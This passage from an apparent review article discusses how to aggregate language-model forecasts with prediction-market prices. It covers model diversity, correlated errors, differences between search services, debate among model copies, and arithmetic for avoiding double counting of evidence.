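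Caution can't explain the whole improvement, because the learned methods were also better at ranking true statements above false ones, a task on which the plain average did no better than chance. Still, Douven tested models without access to current news, and even the market price at the end of a model's training period was much more accurate than the model. On the full set of 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025 scored 0.132.

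Leaked answers can also mislead an aggregator about which models to include. On the full set, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten larger ones. On the 94 questions without leaks, it was only 9% worse.

Combining two carefully chosen language models may be enough to beat the best single one. Peng and colleagues studied 70 combinations of model, prompt and available information from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability. They divided these into 16 overlapping comparison groups and learned the weights for combining forecasts on separate questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters beat the strongest single forecaster, and adding more models didn't consistently help. Each group had about 70 pairs, so luck may explain part of the pairs' success if Peng and colleagues picked the winning pairs by their scores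 on the test questions.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examines how to allocate a fixed number of forecasts per question among models. With five forecasts, the best allocation used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), an aggregator should choose the most accurate models if their errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, a less accurate but more varied set can be better.

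A panel's variety doesn't always compensate for its weaker members. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about new ventures with their later results, and every combination of models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with using each model separately, but no mixture significantly beat the best model. These comparisons favour the single model somewhat, because the researchers identified it after seeing the results. An aggregator who doesn't know which model will do best may still prefer the mixture.

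Lower error correlation may also do little to prevent the mistakes that matter most, in which both models accept a false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used readings of models' internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

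### Varying the evidence and the prompts

Two copies of one model can have different evidence if they read different web pages. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what four search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. After the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to four language models, so that the models could not find pages written later. When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results practically revealed the answer to up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters.

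The search services returned largely different pages for the same queries. Changing the service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. All the models were less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information contributed almost three times as much to it as misreading the available pages.

Models given the same search results will therefore probably miss many of the same facts. Giving each model results from a different search service could help, though a change in accuracy wouldn't prove that their errors had become less correlated.

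Separate web pages can repeat one original report, so Tao and colleagues merged nearly identical results to keep repeated coverage from looking like extra evidence. A rewritten version of the same story is harder to detect and would need the same correction as a rumour that reaches a voter through several friends.

Varying the prompts had less effect in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments. Giving each copy of a model a different prompt improved team accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Raising the randomness setting changed team error by at most about 1%.

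Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the error they shared on each question almost unchanged. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved in accuracy at least as much.

### Forecasts that already contain the market price

If a model sees the market price before it makes a forecast, its answer and the price are no longer separate evidence. Suppose the price implies a 60% chance that the mayor will win, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model then finds evidence that the traders don't have, which doubles the odds. The model should answer 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. This answer already includes the price, so the aggregator should use it alone.

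Averaging the model's log odds with those of the price would lower the answer to 68%, because this halves the weight of the model's new evidence. Adding them would raise it to 82%, because this counts the price twice. But if the traders had already read the same evidence, the right answer would be 60%, because the model would have counted that evidence twice. An aggregator who can't tell how much of the evidence was new could use 68% as a compromise.

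Tao and colleagues avoided the first kind of double counting by hiding search results that showed a question's market price and giving their models no other access to it. The models' forecasts were less accurate than the price, but combining the two could still improve on the price if the models' errors differed enough from the market's.

The aggregator can measure how much a model relies on the price by asking it once without the price and once with it. Suppose a model answers 80% without seeing the price, and 70% after seeing a price of 60%. It has moved halfway to the price. If the aggregator averages 70% with 60%, it gets 65%, which gives the price three quarters of the weight and the model's own research one quarter. Keeping the 80% answer lets the aggregator choose the weights directly, using past questions to learn how much the research adds to the price.
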